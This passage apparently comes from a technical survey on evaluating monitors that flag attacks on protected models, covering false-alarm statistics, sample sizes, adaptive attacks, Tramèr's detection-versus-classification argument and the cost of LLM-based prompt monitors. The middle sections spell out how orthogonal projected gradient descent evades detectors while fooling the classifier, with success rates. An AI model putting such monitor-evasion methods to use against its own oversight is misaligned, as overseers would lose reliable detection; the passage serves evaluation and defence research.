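False alarms add up in the same way when a system runs several monitors and raises an alarm if any of them does. If monitor i has a false-alarm rate of φᵢ and the monitors' false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

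1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₖ)

If three monitors each raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, and do so independently, at least one of them will raise a false alarm on 14.3% of clean inputs. Without independence, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5% to 15%. It is likely to be below 14.3% when all the monitors check the same protected model, because an ordinary mistake by that model can make every monitor disagree with it at once.

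A fair comparison keeps the combined false-alarm rate fixed. To keep it at or below 1% with three monitors, an operator can limit each one's false-alarm rate to a third of a percent, which works whether or not the false alarms are independent. Each monitor then needs a stricter threshold and will catch fewer attacks. The 98% detection rate that Leong found for two or three classifiers together is therefore an upper limit on what they would detect if their combined false-alarm rate were held to that of a single classifier.

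### How many inputs does a test need?

GPT-4o mini's 83.7% detection rate comes from 41 of 49 prompts, too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed rate p among n inputs, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval for 41 out of 49 runs from 71.0% to 91.5%. For the false-alarm rate, which comes from 7 of 1,000 prompts, it runs from 0.34% to 1.44%. The million requests in the earlier example could therefore produce anywhere from about 3,400 to 14,400 false alarms.

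A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the test used n clean inputs, the upper end of a 95% interval for the rate is about 3.7/n, which is 2.5% for 150 inputs and 0.37% for 1,000. Leong reports both cases. Showing that a monitor meets the 0.0084% needed in the example would take about 44,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. Few studies test that many, but *VoteAlign* (2026) ran its image detector on 100,000 clean pictures and counted 27 false alarms, an observed rate of 0.027% with an upper limit of 0.0372%.

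These formulas assume that the inputs are independent. In the web-agent benchmark, several detectors raised no alarms in 60 runs on ordinary pages, but those runs used only 20 different pages, three times each. Attack collections can be repetitive too. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published set contained the same harmful request with different suffixes. A detector could do well on that set just by recognising the request, so they built a new set with 850 different requests.

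### Counting the attacks that get through

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who has its weights, and one who knows how it was trained but has to train a substitute. The choice of attacker can change the result. For example, Grosse and colleagues' extra-class detector caught 98.5% of attacks on digits when the attacker didn't know about it, and none when the attacker had its weights.

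*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke many defences for language models and concluded that a defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not count as robust.

An attack designed to evade the monitor may fool the protected model less often and still do more harm. Here is an invented example with 1,000 attempts for each attack:

| Attack | Fools the protected model | Share of those flagged | Gets through |
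|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the monitor | 900 | 90% | 90 |
| Takes the monitor into account | 400 | 50% | 200 |

The last column shows the most useful result. Someone who looked only at the protected model's errors would think the second attack was weaker. A detection rate that includes failed attempts would also be misleading, because flagging an attack that didn't work prevents no harm.

### Attacks that satisfy two conditions

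A joint attack usually minimises L + λg, where L is low when the protected model gives the attacker's chosen label, g is the monitor's alarm score, and λ sets how much the alarm score counts. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that such an attack can fail even when a suitable perturbation exists. It may use up its budget pushing the alarm score far below the threshold while the protected model still gives the right answer, which they call "perturbation waste". No single λ is sure to prevent this throughout the search.

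Their first remedy is to work on one condition at a time. At each step, the attack lowers L if the protected model does not yet give the chosen label, and otherwise lowers g. However, a step that lowers one can raise the other. Their second version therefore removes the part of the step that would affect the other score. When the attack is lowering L, it moves against

∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

Suppose ∇L is (3, 1) and ∇g is (−1, 1). A small step against ∇L lowers L but raises the alarm score. The formula gives (2, 2), which is at right angles to ∇g. A small step against (2, 2) still lowers L and leaves the alarm score almost unchanged.

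Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors that nobody had broken. They counted a success only if the protected model gave a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector raised no alarm. These are the success rates with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, using the better of the two versions:

| Detector | What it checks | Success rate in the original tests | New attack, 5% false alarms | New attack, 50% false alarms |
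|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Signs of weaknesses planted during training | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| DLA | Activations in the dense layers | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| SID | Differences between two classifiers' scores | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| SPAM | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At a budget of 8/255 and 5% false alarms, every attack on all four detectors succeeded.

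SID is the most relevant of the four because it is close to a disagreement monitor. Its second classifier has the same structure as the first but takes a mathematically transformed version of the image, and a detector uses the differences between their scores. SID's reported AUC was at least 0.95 for each attack in the original tests.

The result for DLA also shows that most of the apparent robustness in the earlier test by Sperl and colleagues came from the choice of attack. In that test, a joint attack needed changes equivalent to about 23 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. The evidence on SPAM is a little weaker because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector in a simpler form.

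### Tramèr's check on detection claims

A newly published detector may not yet have been tested against a strong adaptive attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge its results in the meantime. The method treats the protected model and its monitor as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture.

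Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. When a picture z arrives, the classifier follows two steps:

1. Run the system on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that picture.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get z. If the system labels z, the label is correct because z is within ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search will find an accepted picture, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find a different accepted picture, but that picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

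Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The second step can be too slow to finish. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to four brightness steps either way, there are up to 9³⁰⁷² pictures to search, or about 10²⁹³¹. Faster search methods exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted picture when the system is a neural network.

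Because of this, a strong detection result does not directly contradict researchers' failure to build an equally robust classifier that runs at a practical speed. Tramèr argues that such a result is still suspicious. The construction needs no extra training data, only extra computation after training, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. For example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new images. Nobody knows how to use a large amount of extra computation to make a classifier much more robust, so a detector that implies such a classifier is either a breakthrough or weaker than its tests suggest.

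Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, using this lower limit on each system's robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on clean pictures)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error rate of 5%. These rates imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the detector's perturbation budget. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The 12 included feature squeezing and the extra-class detector of Grosse and colleagues, and later attacks defeated both.

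The check also casts doubt on a result in *A Few Large Shifts*. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its classifier and detector together flagged or correctly labelled 99.27% of CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD with a budget of 8/255. If that result held for every attack, the system's robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition would be about 88% or more, because it also accepted and correctly labelled 88.7% of clean images. The result probably does not hold for every attack, because the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only about 79% at half that budget.

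Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε, so allowing a system to reject inputs roughly doubles the perturbation it can handle. Results for certified defences, which have a mathematical guarantee, fit this closely. One certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at a perturbation of 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

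The proof requires a distance measure under which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. It doesn't directly cover adversarial patches, whose size researchers usually measure by area.

### Running cost and delay

Tests should also report a monitor's price and speed, including the delay for the slowest inputs. In Leong's trial with two chat models, the protected model, GPT-4o mini, typically took 0.67 seconds to score a prompt, and the monitor, GPT-4.1, took 1.15 seconds. Running one after the other typically took 1.83 seconds, but one prompt in 20 took more than 2.67 seconds. Leong estimates that running them at the same time would take about 1.2 seconds, so the user would mostly be waiting for the monitor. The monitor cost 22 cents per thousand prompts, compared with 2 cents for the protected model.

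Some detectors are far slower. The version of SPAM that Bryniarski and colleagues tested handled one image per second, so a million images would take more than 11 days on one machine.

Reviewers' time can cost more than the computation. In the example with a million requests, GPT-4o mini would cost about $33 at the prices Leong recorded. If a reviewer spent one minute on each alarm, the 7,083 alarms would take 118 hours. GPT-5.1 would cost about $300 and, at its measured rates, catch ten more attacks with 1,000 fewer false alarms. Saving about 17 hours of review could easily cover the extra $267. But the estimate of 1,000 fewer false alarms is based on only 1,000 test prompts, where GPT-5.1 raised six false alarms and GPT-4o mini raised seven, and that difference could easily be chance.
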